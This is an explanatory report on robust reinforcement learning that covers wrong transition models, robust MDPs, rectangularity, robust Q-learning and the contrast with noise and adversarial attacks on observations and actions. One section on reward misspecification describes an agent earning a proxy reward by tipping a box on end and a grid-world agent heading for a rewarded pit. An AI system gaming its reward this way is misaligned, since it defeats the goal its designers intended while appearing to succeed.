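# Robustness to a wrong transition model in reinforcement learning, and how it differs from robustness to noise and to attack

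## Background: learning a policy from a model that may be wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that chooses actions, learns from numerical rewards how to act over a sequence of steps. Its rule for choosing actions is called its policy. Engineers usually train the agent in a model of the world, such as a physics simulator, because practice on real machines is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous. The model predicts how the world responds to each action, and some of those predictions will be wrong. A policy is robust to a wrong model if it still performs well when the world responds differently than the model predicts.

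*Learning Robust Options* (Mankowitz, Mann and colleagues, 2018) describes a two-link robot arm that has to lift a box. An agent trained on the equations of motion for one arm length may fail with an arm of another length, although the task is the same. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2019) describes a factory that has to replace a similar arm with one whose specifications do not quite match. Combining the two examples, a factory could train a policy for a short arm, later replace the arm with a longer one, and keep the old policy.

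### States, actions and the value of a policy

Researchers write such a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has five parts. The states $S$ are the situations that can arise; for the arm, a state might hold the joint angles, joint speeds and box position. The actions $A$ are what the agent can do, here the torques it applies through the motors. The transition model $P(s' \mid s,a)$, also called the dynamics, gives the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The reward $r(s,a)$ is a number for each step, such as 1 while the box is on the shelf and 0 otherwise. The discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

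A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. Running it produces a stream of rewards, and their discounted sum is the return. Since the return varies from run to run, the agent maximises its average, the expected return. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, writes it with the transition model in plain view:

$$R(\pi,P)=\mathbb{E}^{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\Big].$$

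The value function $v^{\pi,P}(s)$ is the same average for runs that start in state $s$. It satisfies the Bellman equation, a recursion in which the value of a state equals the expected immediate reward plus the expected discounted value of the next state.

$$v^{\pi,P}(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v^{\pi,P}(s')\Big]$$

The superscript includes $P$ because a policy's value depends on the transition model. Replacing the short arm with the long one changes $P$, and therefore the value of the policy the agent learned, but leaves the states, actions, rewards and discount factor the same.

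It is hard to tell from the size of a model error how much a policy's value will change. With finitely many states, the solution to the Bellman equations is $v=(I-\gamma L)^{-1}r^{\pi}$, where $L$ is the matrix of state-to-state probabilities under the policy and $r^{\pi}$ lists the expected one-step rewards. Because this formula inverts a matrix that contains the transition probabilities, an error in one state's probabilities can affect the value of every state that leads to it. Grand-Clément points out that a policy that does well under the estimated probabilities may not do well under others, even close ones.

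In one of his small examples, action 1 leads from a start state to a good state with probability $p$ and to a bad state otherwise, while action 2 reverses these probabilities. The good state gives a reward of 1 and the bad state gives 0, and both lead back to the start. Always choosing action 1 gives a discounted return of $p\,\gamma/(1-\gamma^2)$, which is about $4.74\,p$ when $\gamma=0.9$. If the model has $p=0.6$ but the true value is $0.4$, the agent chooses action 1, expects 2.84 and gets 1.89, while action 2 would have given 2.84. If the model has $p=0.9$ but the true value is $0.6$, the forecast is further off, but the agent loses nothing because action 1 is still the best choice. Only the smaller error reduces the agent's return, because the model's value and the true value lie on opposite sides of $p=0.5$, where the best action changes.

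### Where the model comes from, and how it goes wrong

Mankowitz and colleagues (2018) describe practical reinforcement learning as building a model and then running a learning algorithm on it to find a good policy. The single model on which the agent trains is called the nominal model. They list three ways to obtain one, each with its own kind of error.

An engineer can estimate the transition probabilities from a limited, noisy batch of data. If the log contains twenty attempts at some grip and the box slipped in three, the estimate is 15%, but the true rate could plausibly be 5% or 30%. More data reduces this error, at least for the states and actions the log covers.

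The model may instead be a simplified simulator that someone supplies, as in the paper's examples of power generation and mining. Errors then come from what the simulator leaves out, and extra measurements may not help. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) lists many such omissions. Most robot simulators treat links as perfectly rigid, though real ones bend and vibrate under load. They reduce the contact between gripper and object to a few points or springs. They rarely include the battery, so a simulated motor delivers torque that the real one cannot when the voltage drops.

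The third route is to derive the equations from physics. The equations may then be right while their parameters (lengths, masses, friction) are those of a different machine, as with the replaced arm. The 2018 paper concentrates on this case.

Small physical differences between two robots of the same type can ruin a policy. *SPACE* (Lee, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) compares two Franka Research 3 arms, one built in 2022 and the other in 2024, under the same controller. The researchers recorded a movement on the first arm and replayed the identical commands on both. The average position error was 6.3 mm on the first arm and 32.6 mm on the second. A policy that moved a box from the floor to a desk succeeded in 98% of trials on the first arm and 18% on the second. When the researchers raised the weight of the box from 90 to 530 grams, success fell to zero because the arm gripped the box but failed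 to lift it. The comparison involves only one pair of arms, and the policy learned by imitating recorded demonstrations, without any reward, so we can infer little from it about how reinforcement learning would have performed.

Why not simply build a better model? Partly because nobody can build a perfect one. Aljalbout and colleagues separate two quantities that are easy to run together. The dynamics gap measures how far the simulated transition probabilities lie from the real ones, averaged over the states and actions that occur in reality:

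$$G_{\text{dyn}}=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\text{real}}\big[D\big(P_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,P_{\text{real}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\big],$$

where $D$ is some measure of the difference between two distributions. The performance gap is the difference between a policy's expected return in simulation and in reality. They argue that removing the first gap entirely is impractical and also unnecessary, since a policy can transfer well if it tolerates the difference. (A small performance gap proves little by itself, though. An arm that never moves earns nothing in either place and has no gap at all. What counts is the return in deployment.)

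The second step of the recipe can also go wrong, because a learning algorithm searches for whatever earns a high return in the model, including errors that inflate the return. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that policies can do very well in simulation by exploiting its inaccuracies. A model that fits its data better also does not reliably yield a better policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites experiments by Lambert and colleagues on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, in which the correlation between a model's fit and the resulting reward was as low as 0.07. Lambert and colleagues could also alter a model so that the return halved while the fit stayed the same.

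### Three senses of "misspecification"

The literature calls this problem model misspecification, and unfortunately uses the same phrase for other things.

Here, a model is wrong if the transition dynamics used in training differ from those in deployment. *Reinforcement Learning under Model Mismatch* (Roy, Xu and Pokutta, 2017) describes an agent that cannot access the true environment and learns from a simulator with reasonably close dynamics. The 2019 continuous-control paper by Mankowitz and colleagues also considers robustness only to changes in the transition dynamics, but its introduction more loosely includes sensor noise, actuator noise and action delays among the changes a robust policy might face. It is debatable whether noise belongs on that list and where deliberate attack fits.

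A second sense of misspecification concerns features, the quantities that describe the state to a policy or value function. Features can be too poor for the task even when the transition model is exactly right. In *Iterative Hierarchical Optimization for Misspecified Problems (IHOMP)*, Mankowitz, Mann and Mannor (2016) illustrate this with an S-shaped maze and an agent that can represent only policies that move in a straight line. No such policy reaches the goal, however well the agent knows the maze. In *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the word in a closely related way, for a model class too simple to represent the environment, and note that the resulting error can persist even with unlimited data and no noise.

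The two senses overlap. *On the Model-Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Yang, 2023) includes the case where the learner chooses from a family of transition models that does not contain the true one. That learner also ends up with wrong transitions, but it keeps collecting data from the true environment while it learns, whereas the factory's agent trained on the short arm and had no experience of the long one.

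Third, the reward can be wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) describes this as a gap between the proxy reward that drives learning and the true reward that the designers wanted. If the factory rewards its agent whenever the top edge of the box passes a certain height, the agent may earn the reward by tipping the box on end. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026) tests two rewards in a small grid world with pits. With a reward of 20 for falling into a pit, the best policy under the written reward goes straight to the nearest pit, and all ten training runs found that policy. With a reward of 5, the agent also went for the pit, but the best policy avoids it, so the behaviour came from a failure of learning rather than from the written reward.

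A method that protects against one of these faults may not protect against another. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that methods that guard against changed dynamics do not address a change in the objective. For example, an agent that can tip the box with an arm of any length is robust to errors in the transition model, but it is still useless to the factory if the the objective is no longer to tip the box.

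Mankowitz and colleagues' 2018 paper on skills uses "model misspecification" for both poor features and uncertain transitions, while the 2019 paper uses it only for wrong transitions. So when the 2018 paper reports that a method mitigates model misspecification, the reader has to check which of the two problems the method addresses. From here on, this report uses the unqualified term "model misspecification" for wrong transitions and "feature-based misspecification" for poor features.

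### Options: skills that last several steps

An option is a multi-step skill that the agent can select as if it were a single action. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria et al., 2025) defines it as a triple $\langle \mathcal{I},\pi,\beta\rangle$. For the skill of opening a door, the initiation set $\mathcal{I}$ contains the states where the skill may start, such as standing within reach of a closed door. The option's policy $\pi$ issues the motor commands that turn the handle and push the door. The termination rule $\beta$ gives the probability of stopping in each state, which is near 1 once the door is open. A higher-level policy decides which option to run next.

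Such skills let an agent explore and plan in longer steps, and trace an outcome to one of a few decisions instead of one of hundreds. The agent can also reuse skills across tasks.

Options can also compensate for poor features. In the S-shaped maze, Mankowitz, Mann and Mannor divide the space into five regions and train one straight-line option for each. The five options in sequence solve the maze, which no single straight line can do. This does not address a wrong transition model, because the agent trains in the same maze it has to solve.

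A skill can even be a liability when the transition model is wrong. Klissarov and colleagues mention a stuck door that needs an unusual push and jiggle. A rigid skill may fail on this door, while a policy that chooses each small movement as it goes might open it. In the MDP, the stuck door is a change in $P$, because the same push in the same state now leads to a different next state. Robust options are skills trained against a set of possible dynamics, such as easy and stiff doors, so that they do not depend on the nominal door.

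Two questions then need evidence. The first is whether robustness to wrong transitions is a separate goal, or whether a policy trained to withstand random noise or an opponent's tampering would already have it. The second is which methods achieve it. A high return on the nominal model is not evidence of this robustness. The policy must perform well under dynamics that differ from those in which it collected its experience, preferably including some that its designers did not anticipate.

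## Theory: planning against a set of possible dynamics

If nobody can say which transition model is right, one option is to plan for several at once. The designer collects the models that could plausibly be true into an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$ and looks for the policy with the best guaranteed return:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\;R(\pi,P).$$

An MDP with this objective is called a robust MDP. For the factory, the set might contain the dynamics of every arm between 40 and 60 cm long, and a policy's score would be its lowest expected return across those lengths. If the set contains only the nominal model, the minimum has no effect and the problem is an ordinary MDP.

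The formula can be read as a game in which the agent commits to a policy and an adversary who has seen it picks the model in the set that gives that policy the lowest return. That return is a lower bound on what the policy earns under every model in the set, including the true one if the set contains it. The adversary is there to provide this bound, and its presence does not imply that the factory's suppliers are hostile.

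Grand-Clément traces robust MDPs to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave, but the modern theory took shape about thirty years later. Bagnell, Ng and Schneider (2001), in *Solving Uncertain Markov Decision Problems*, set the problem up as a game, and showed that it is intractable in general but tractable for some sets. Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, and Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, separately worked out a recursion that solves the tractable cases. Journal versions of both papers followed in 2005. (Nilim and El Ghaoui remark that Bagnell and colleagues had already written the recursion down, without a proof.)

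### A choice between two roads

A driver can take a fast road or a slow one. The fast road gives a reward of 10 if it is clear and 0 if it is blocked, and under the nominal model it is clear with probability 0.9. The slow road always gives a reward of 7. The fast road's expected reward is 9, so an ordinary planner takes it.

Now suppose that the true probability could be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.95. The fast road then guarantees an average of only 6, and the robust choice flips to the slow road. Whether the driver is better off depends on what the true probability turns out to be:

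| True probability that the fast road is clear | Fast road | Slow road | Effect of choosing the slow road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 6 | 7 | gains 1 |
| 0.70 | 7 | 7 | none |
| 0.90 (the nominal model) | 9 | 7 | loses 2 |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 7 | loses 2.5 |

So if the nominal model was right, planning for the worst case leaves the driver 2 worse off. The worst-case rule does not depend on how likely each probability is. Only the lower end of the interval affects the choice here. If it rises from 0.6 to 0.75, the driver goes back to the fast road.

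### The robust Bellman equation

With many steps, the planner cannot simply list every policy and every model. The recursion from the early 2000s handles one step at a time. Let $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ be the set of possible next-state distributions after action $a$ in state $s$. The robust Bellman equation is

$$v(s)=\max_{a}\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,v(s')\Big].$$

It differs from the ordinary equation for the best policy only in the inner minimum. For each action, the planner finds the distribution in the set that puts the most weight on bad next states, then chooses the action whose worst case is best. For the fast road, taking this minimum lowers the value from 9 to 6.

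To solve the equation, start with any guess $v$, compute the right-hand side for every state, and use the result as the next guess. Call one such sweep $T$. It works because $T$ is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two guesses closer together. The proof is short. Let $v$ and $w$ be two guesses that differ by at most $d$ in any state. Since the probabilities in $p$ sum to 1,

$$\sum_{s'}p(s')v(s')\;\le\;\sum_{s'}p(s')w(s')+d\qquad\text{for every }p.$$

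The inequality still holds after taking the minimum over $p$ on both sides. Multiplying by $\gamma$ shrinks the gap to $\gamma d$, and neither adding the reward nor taking the maximum over actions can widen it. Hence $Tv(s)\le Tw(s)+\gamma d$. The same argument with $v$ and $w$ swapped gives

$$\max_s|Tv(s)-Tw(s)|\;\le\;\gamma\,\max_s|v(s)-w(s)|.$$

The equation therefore has exactly one solution, and the sweeps converge to it from any starting guess, with each sweep multiplying the error by at most $\gamma$. Grand-Clément also bounds the loss from stopping early. If the guess is within $\epsilon$ of the solution, the policy that looks best under that guess has a guaranteed return within $2\epsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ of the best possible. With $\gamma=0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, a planner who starts from zero needs at most 72 sweeps to get a policy within 0.1 of the best.

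Each sweep takes more computation than an ordinary one because it must also compute the minimum. For sets based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, Nilim and El Ghaoui reduce the minimum to a search over a single number. This increases total computation by a factor of only about $\log(1/\epsilon)$, which they describe as "practically no extra computing cost".

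However, the proof does not relate the solution $v$ to the robust objective. Grand-Clément points out that a robust Bellman operator can be defined for any closed uncertainty set and is always a contraction with a unique solution, but for some sets that solution solves a different problem.

### Rectangularity

The two problems agree if the adversary can choose the worst distribution for each state and action separately. This property of the set is called rectangularity by state-action pair. Iyengar describes it as a form of independence, in which the adversary's choice at one step does not limit its later choices. He also warns that such an adversary is not always a suitable model.

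For example, if the replacement arm is 5 cm too long, it is 5 cm too long in every pose. A set of real arms is not rectangular, because the dynamics in one state determine the arm's length, and therefore the dynamics in every other state. To use the recursion, the designer has to enlarge the set to include impossible arms that are long when reaching up and short when reaching down. The guarantee still holds because the enlarged set contains every real arm, but the policy may be far more cautious than necessary.

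A weaker assumption is rectangularity by state, under which the adversary still treats each state separately but may have to trade off the actions within it. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026), in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, study sets in which the adversary has a fixed budget of error per state, so error used to spoil one action is not available for another. They report that this typically makes the policy less conservative and improves its performance.

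With such sets, the best policy may have to choose at random. In Grand-Clément's example, action 1 leads to a good state with probability $p$ and action 2 leads there with probability $1-p$, where $p$ can be anything from 0 to 1. An agent that always picks action 1 earns nothing if $p=0$, and one that always picks action 2 earns nothing if $p=1$. An agent that tosses a coin reaches the good state half the time whatever $p$ is, which is worth 2.37 when $\gamma=0.9$. The coin helps because the adversary cannot make both actions bad at once. Under rectangularity by state-action pair, it could, because each action has a separate worst case. A random mixture then earns a weighted average of the actions' worst values, which can never exceed the largest of them, so some deterministic policy is always optimal.

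The same example shows why the shape of the set matters. Suppose that $p$ is either 0 or 1 and stays fixed. The agent can choose its first action by tossing a coin, see which state it reaches, and know from then on which action is good. That policy guarantees 4.29 instead of 2.37, but the agent has to remember the first outcome. If the set also includes everything between 0 and 1, the adversary can pick $p=0.5$, under which both actions are equally good and the agent has nothing to learn. More generally, Grand-Clément proves that if the set is closed, rectangular by state and convex (meaning that it contains every mixture of its members), then some policy that depends only on the current state is optimal.

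Under those conditions, it also does not matter whether the policy or the model is chosen first. The robust policy is an ordinary optimal policy for one pessimistic model in the set, such as the model with a 0.6 chance of a clear road. The planner still needs the recursion to find that model and to choose between actions that the model may leave tied. At $p=0.5$, where the actions are tied, an ordinary planner could always pick action 1, which would guarantee nothing.

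### What goes wrong without it

Without rectangularity, even working out how badly a given policy might do can be NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently on every large problem. Grand-Clément's proof, adapted from one by Goh and colleagues, uses $n$ towns joined by one-way roads. The agent starts in its home town, makes no decisions, and receives a reward of 1 whenever it is in that town. The adversary chooses the probability of each road, with the unusual constraint that the probabilities of the roads into each town must sum to 1, just as those of the roads out of it do. This constraint breaks rectangularity because the adversary can't choose each town's probabilities independently.

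The adversary tries to keep the agent away from home for as long as possible, but the constraint limits the average round trip to $n$ steps. The worst-case return equals $1/(1-\gamma^n)$ if some tour visits every town once and comes home, and is higher otherwise. Computing the worst-case return is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether such a tour exists, which is a classic NP-hard problem.

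In 2001, Bagnell and colleagues gave convexity as the condition that makes the problem tractable. The set in this proof is convex, so the towns example shows that convexity is not enough by itself. Iyengar similarly complains that the earlier papers never discussed the role of rectangularity.

A second failure is that there may be no single policy that is best from every starting distribution. In an example of Grand-Clément's, two states A and B share the same unknown $p$ between 0 and 1, and only the first reward counts. In A the best action pays $1-p$ on average. In B the agent can take 0 for certain or accept a gamble worth $2p-1$. An agent that knows it will start in B should refuse the gamble, since it could be worth $-1$. But suppose that the agent starts in A or B with equal probability. If it always refuses, its guarantee is 0, because the adversary sets $p=1$ and A pays nothing.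 If it accepts half the time, its average return is

$$\tfrac12(1-p)+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12(2p-1)=\tfrac14$$

for every $p$. The gamble in B acts as insurance against a bad result in A. Insurance of this kind works only because $p$ is shared. An adversary who could choose $p$ separately in each state would set it to 1 in A and 0 in B, and the hedging agent would end up with $-\tfrac14$.

No looser condition can replace rectangularity in general. Grand-Clément shows that, for closed convex sets, the robust Bellman equation gives the right answer for every choice of rewards, starting distribution and discount factor only if the set is rectangular by state. When there are at least two states and two actions, the existence of a policy that is best from every start also requires the set to be rectangular by state. Requiring a result to hold for every choice of rewards is demanding, though, and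 some other sets remain tractable when the rewards have a special form.

### Learning the robust policy from samples

The recursion needs the nominal probabilities, because the set is built around them. An agent that trains in a simulator usually cannot access these probabilities directly and only sees one next state at a time. Roy and colleagues address this by splitting the worst-case expectation into the nominal expectation, which the agent can estimate by sampling, and a correction for the worst shift in the probabilities, which it can calculate.

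Their method modifies Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table of numbers $Q(s,a)$, each an estimate of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well afterwards. The designer supplies a region $\hat U(s,a)$ of possible shifts $x$ in the next-state probabilities. The agent takes action $a$ in the simulator, observes the next state $s'$, and updates the table. For rewards (the paper uses costs), the update is

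$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')+\gamma\min_{x\in\hat U(s,a)}\sum_j x_j\,v(j)\Big],$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size that shrinks over time and $v(j)$ is the largest entry in the table for state $j$. Without the last term, this is ordinary Q-learning. On the fast road, the samples average 9, the worst shift moves 0.3 of probability from "clear" to "blocked", and the correction is $-3$. The slow road needs no correction. The agent therefore learns 6 and 7 and takes the slow road, although it has only ever practised with a 0.9 chance of a clear run.

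The correction can change the policy only if the regions differ between actions. If the designer uses the same $\hat U$ for every state and action, the correction subtracts the same number from every reward. In a discounted task that never ends, this leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged, so the robust policy is the nominal policy with lower predicted returns.

Roy and colleagues prove that the updates converge, but the conditions are tight. Since the agent does not know the nominal probabilities, it cannot tell whether a shift would push one of them below 0 or above 1. The region $\hat U$ therefore includes some impossible shifts. Let $\beta$ measure how far it extends beyond the possible ones. The theorem requires $\gamma(1+\beta)<1$, and bounds the error, as a fraction of the largest value in the correct table, by

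$$\varepsilon=\frac{\gamma\beta}{1-\gamma(1+\beta)}.$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, the error can be as large as 10% when the excess $\beta$ is 0.01, and 82% when $\beta$ is 0.05. The theorem does not apply when $\beta$ is above 0.11, or above about 0.01 if $\gamma=0.99$. Convergence is exact when $\beta=0$, which requires every nominal probability to be far enough from 0 and 1. Deterministic physics simulators used in robotics do not meet this condition, because they give one next state probability 1 and all the others probability 0.

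The paper also shows that the values learned by ordinary Q-learning can differ from the robust values by as much as the largest value in the table. This error in the predicted values does not necessarily change which action is chosen.

*Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) points out a gap in earlier bounds on the number of samples that robust learning needs. When the uncertainty set shrinks to a single model, the robust problem becomes an ordinary one, so the number of samples needed should fall to the ordinary number. The best earlier bound for KL sets still exceeded that number by a factor of $1/\big(p_{\wedge}(1-\gamma)\big)$, where $p_{\wedge}$ is the smallest positive transition probability in the nominal model. With $p_{\wedge}=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.9$, that is a factor of 1,000. These are upper bounds, so the gap may be due more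 to the proof methods than to the difficulty of the problem.

Memory is also a constraint, because methods that first estimate the whole transition model must store a number for every combination of state, action and next state. *Provably Efficient Q-learning for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) aims for a method that stores only one number per state-action pair, as ordinary Q-learning does, and learns from a single unbroken run under the nominal model. An earlier method with the same aim had an error that shrank like $t^{-1/3}$ after $t$ steps, compared with $t^{-1/2}$ for ordinary Q-learning. Halving the error therefore takes eight times as much data with the earlier method, and four times as much with ordinary Q-learning.

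### Faster algorithms and continuous states

When the set is known, the main alternative to repeated sweeps is robust policy iteration. The planner fixes a policy, computes its worst-case values, switches to any actions those values show to be better, and repeats until the policy stops changing. Several papers from 2026 prove that this method is strongly polynomial for some sets, meaning that the number of arithmetic steps is bounded by a polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, however many digits the probabilities have. *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for $L_{\infty}$ Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) proves this for sets that limit the error in each individual probability. *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with $L_p$ Uncertainty Sets* (Asadi, 2026) extends the result to sets that limit the sum of the errors, and shows that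 some other ways of measuring the error make the problem hard.

Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, added further kinds of set and wrote the problem as one linear program of polynomial size. Grand-Clément's notes also contain a linear program, but it needs a block of variables for every deterministic policy, which is about a million blocks for just 20 states and two actions. All these results assume rectangularity by state-action pair and a fixed discount factor, so they do not guarantee that the algorithms stay fast as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

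For sets that are rectangular only by state, each sweep is harder because the planner must find the best random mixture of actions against an adversary whose budget is shared across actions. Ho and colleagues break this step into small, highly structured problems. In their experiments, the algorithms ran several orders of magnitude faster than a leading commercial solver and were often only a logarithmic factor slower than ordinary planning.

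All of this assumes a table with a finite number of states. A robot arm has continuous joint angles, so the agent has to approximate the value function, for example with a weighted sum of features. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces*, explain why the contraction argument then fails. The robust sweep shrinks the largest error over all states, while fitting the approximation controls an average squared error. Combining the two steps need not shrink either error, so the estimates can diverge.

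One earlier remedy was to assume that no model in the set makes any next state more than $1/\gamma$ times as likely as the nominal model does. With $\gamma=0.9$, the limit is a factor of 1.11. On the fast road, the probability of a blockage rises from 0.1 to 0.4, a factor of 4, so the assumption would rule out even this mild example.

Li and colleagues avoid the assumption by restricting the shape of the set. The designer supplies $K$ simulators, say with different joint frictions or link masses, and in each state the adversary picks a weighted mixture of them. Their algorithm needs only samples from the simulators. It uses on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ of them to find a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best, apart from the error due to the features. This dependence on $\epsilon$ is optimal up to logarithmic factors, because ordinary reinforcement learning already needs that many samples.

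Mixing a simulator of a 40 cm arm with one of a 60 cm arm gives a machine that behaves at each step like one or the other at random, not like a 50 cm arm. A designer who wants protection at 50 cm would need to include a simulator of that length, or hope that a policy that works at 40 cm and 60 cm also works at 50 cm.

### The condition behind every guarantee

Every guarantee in this theory depends on the true dynamics lying in the set. For sets estimated from random data, Grand-Clément states this condition exactly. If the procedure that builds the set captures the true model with probability 95%, the policy achieves at least its guaranteed return with probability at least 95%. The guarantee does not apply when the true model is outside the set. Suppose the driver's interval had been 0.75 to 0.95. The robust choice would have been the fast road, with a guaranteed return of 7.5. If the true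 probability were 0.6, the driver would get 6 on average, less than the guarantee and less than the slow road's return.

A confidence level such as 95% accounts only for sampling error, and it assumes that the data came from the system on which the policy will run. If the data came from a flawed simulator, the interval can be narrow and still exclude the real system's true values.

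## Theory: how a wrong model differs from noise and from attack

The adversary in a robust MDP is only a device for computing a guarantee, but some disturbances do come from a real opponent, and others come from chance. The algorithms and vocabulary for model error, attack and noise look alike. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), which concerns opponents who falsify what an agent sees, warns readers not to confuse that subject with the "robust reinforcement learning" in Mankowitz and colleagues' 2018 and 2019 papers.

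Four questions help to keep the problems apart: what changes, when, what causes it, and whether the agent can find it out from experience.

| Disturbance | What changes | When | Source | Can the agent learn it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | The next state, within a known transition law | At every step | Chance | No, past draws do not predict the next one |
| Fixed wrong model | The transition law | Once, before deployment | The designer's ignorance | Often, if the policy has a memory |
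| Re-chosen dynamics | The transition law | At every step | An opponent, or conditions that keep shifting | No, the last law need not hold at the next step |
| Observation attack | What the agent sees | At every step | An opponent | Partly, since a run of observations can expose a false one |
| Action attack | The action that the machine executes | At every step | An opponent | Not in a way that raises the guarantee |

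A factory robot's gripper is noisy if it slips at random on one lift in twenty. If the robot's arm is replaced with one that is 5 cm too long, the transition law is still fixed but differs from the one in the model. If the arm carries a half-full tank, the sloshing liquid may change how the arm responds from one moment to the next. An intruder could attack the robot's observations by altering the camera image, or its actions by altering the motor commands.

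*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) describes another difference. A change in the dynamics at a single step affects everything that follows because it sends the machine to a different state. A false observation doesn't change the machine's state, so it does harm only if it changes the agent's action.

### The objective for each problem

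Noise does not require a new objective, because the expected return $R(\pi,P)$ already averages over it. This holds even if the transition law itself varies at random. Suppose the law $P_t$ at each step is drawn independently from a known distribution, and the agent never observes it. Grand-Clément proves that every policy then has the same expected return as under the average law $\bar P$. This is because, at every step, the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ under action $a$, averaged over the draws, is $\bar P(s'\mid s,a)$. An ordinary planner can therefore use $\bar P$ alone.

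The result requires independent draws from a known distribution. If the designer knows only that the distribution belongs to some family, each distribution in it gives its own average transition law, and these laws form an uncertainty set. Noise with an unknown distribution is therefore also a model error.

For a fixed wrong model, the objective is the robust MDP's $\max_{\pi}\min_{P\in\mathcal P}R(\pi,P)$, where $\pi$ may use everything the agent has seen so far. For re-chosen dynamics, the minimum runs over rules $\kappa$ that pick a new law from $\mathcal P$ at every step, given the history:

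$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\kappa}\;R(\pi,\kappa).$$

How much the opponent sees before choosing also matters. Grand-Clément distinguishes an opponent who sees the current state and the agent's action, one who sees only the state, and one who chooses before seeing either.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, define the problem of false observations as a state-adversarial MDP. An opponent replaces the true state $s$ with a false one, $\nu(s)$, from a set $B(s)$ of permitted substitutes, such as positions within the error of a GPS receiver. The agent acts on what it sees, while the world moves on from where the agent really is:

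$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\nu}\;\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t r_t\Big],\qquad a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid \nu(s_t)),\quad s_{t+1}\sim P(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t).$$

The transition law $P$ is correct throughout. In one example, a car plans a safe route from the position its sensors report, but drives into a wall because it is somewhere else.

For a given policy, the worst opponent is easy to find. Zhang and colleagues show that a recursion much like the robust Bellman equation converges to the policy's value under that opponent. Finding the best policy under attack is harder. They prove that there may be no memoryless policy, even a randomised one, that is best from every state, because raising the value of one state can require lowering the value of another. In their three-state example, the policy that is optimal without an attack earns nothing when the opponent makes it mistake one state for another, while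 the attack does not reduce the return of a policy that acts at random everywhere.

They can still bound the damage. If the rewards are at most $r_{\max}$ in size, the loss in any state is at most

$$2\Big[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]\,r_{\max}\;\max_{s}\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of actions. With $\gamma=0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the factor in front is 182. No policy can lose more than 10 in that case, so the bound tells us something only if $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ stays below about 0.055. Its main use is as a guide to training, where it favours policies that act almost the same way on similar observations.

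This kind of smoothness does little to help the factory, because a short arm and a long arm can have the same joint angles and still need different torques. In the extreme case, an agent that ignores its sensors is immune to false observations but has no protection against a wrong arm length.

### Two kinds of altered action

*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) defines two criteria for a machine that does not always execute the action its policy chose. Both include an opponent with a policy $\bar\pi$ and a strength $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.

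Under the probabilistic criterion, the opponent takes over completely with probability $\alpha$, so the executed action follows

$$(1-\alpha)\,\pi(a\mid s)+\alpha\,\bar\pi(a\mid s).$$

Under the noisy criterion, which needs actions that can be averaged, such as torques, the machine always executes a blend of the two choices:

$$a=(1-\alpha)\,b+\alpha\,\bar b,\qquad b\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s),\quad \bar b\sim\bar\pi(\cdot\mid s).$$

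Under both criteria, the agent maximises its expected return against the worst $\bar\pi$. Tessler and colleagues compare the first criterion to a sudden push and the second to a constant force. A robot that is heavier than expected behaves somewhat as if a constant force were pushing against it.

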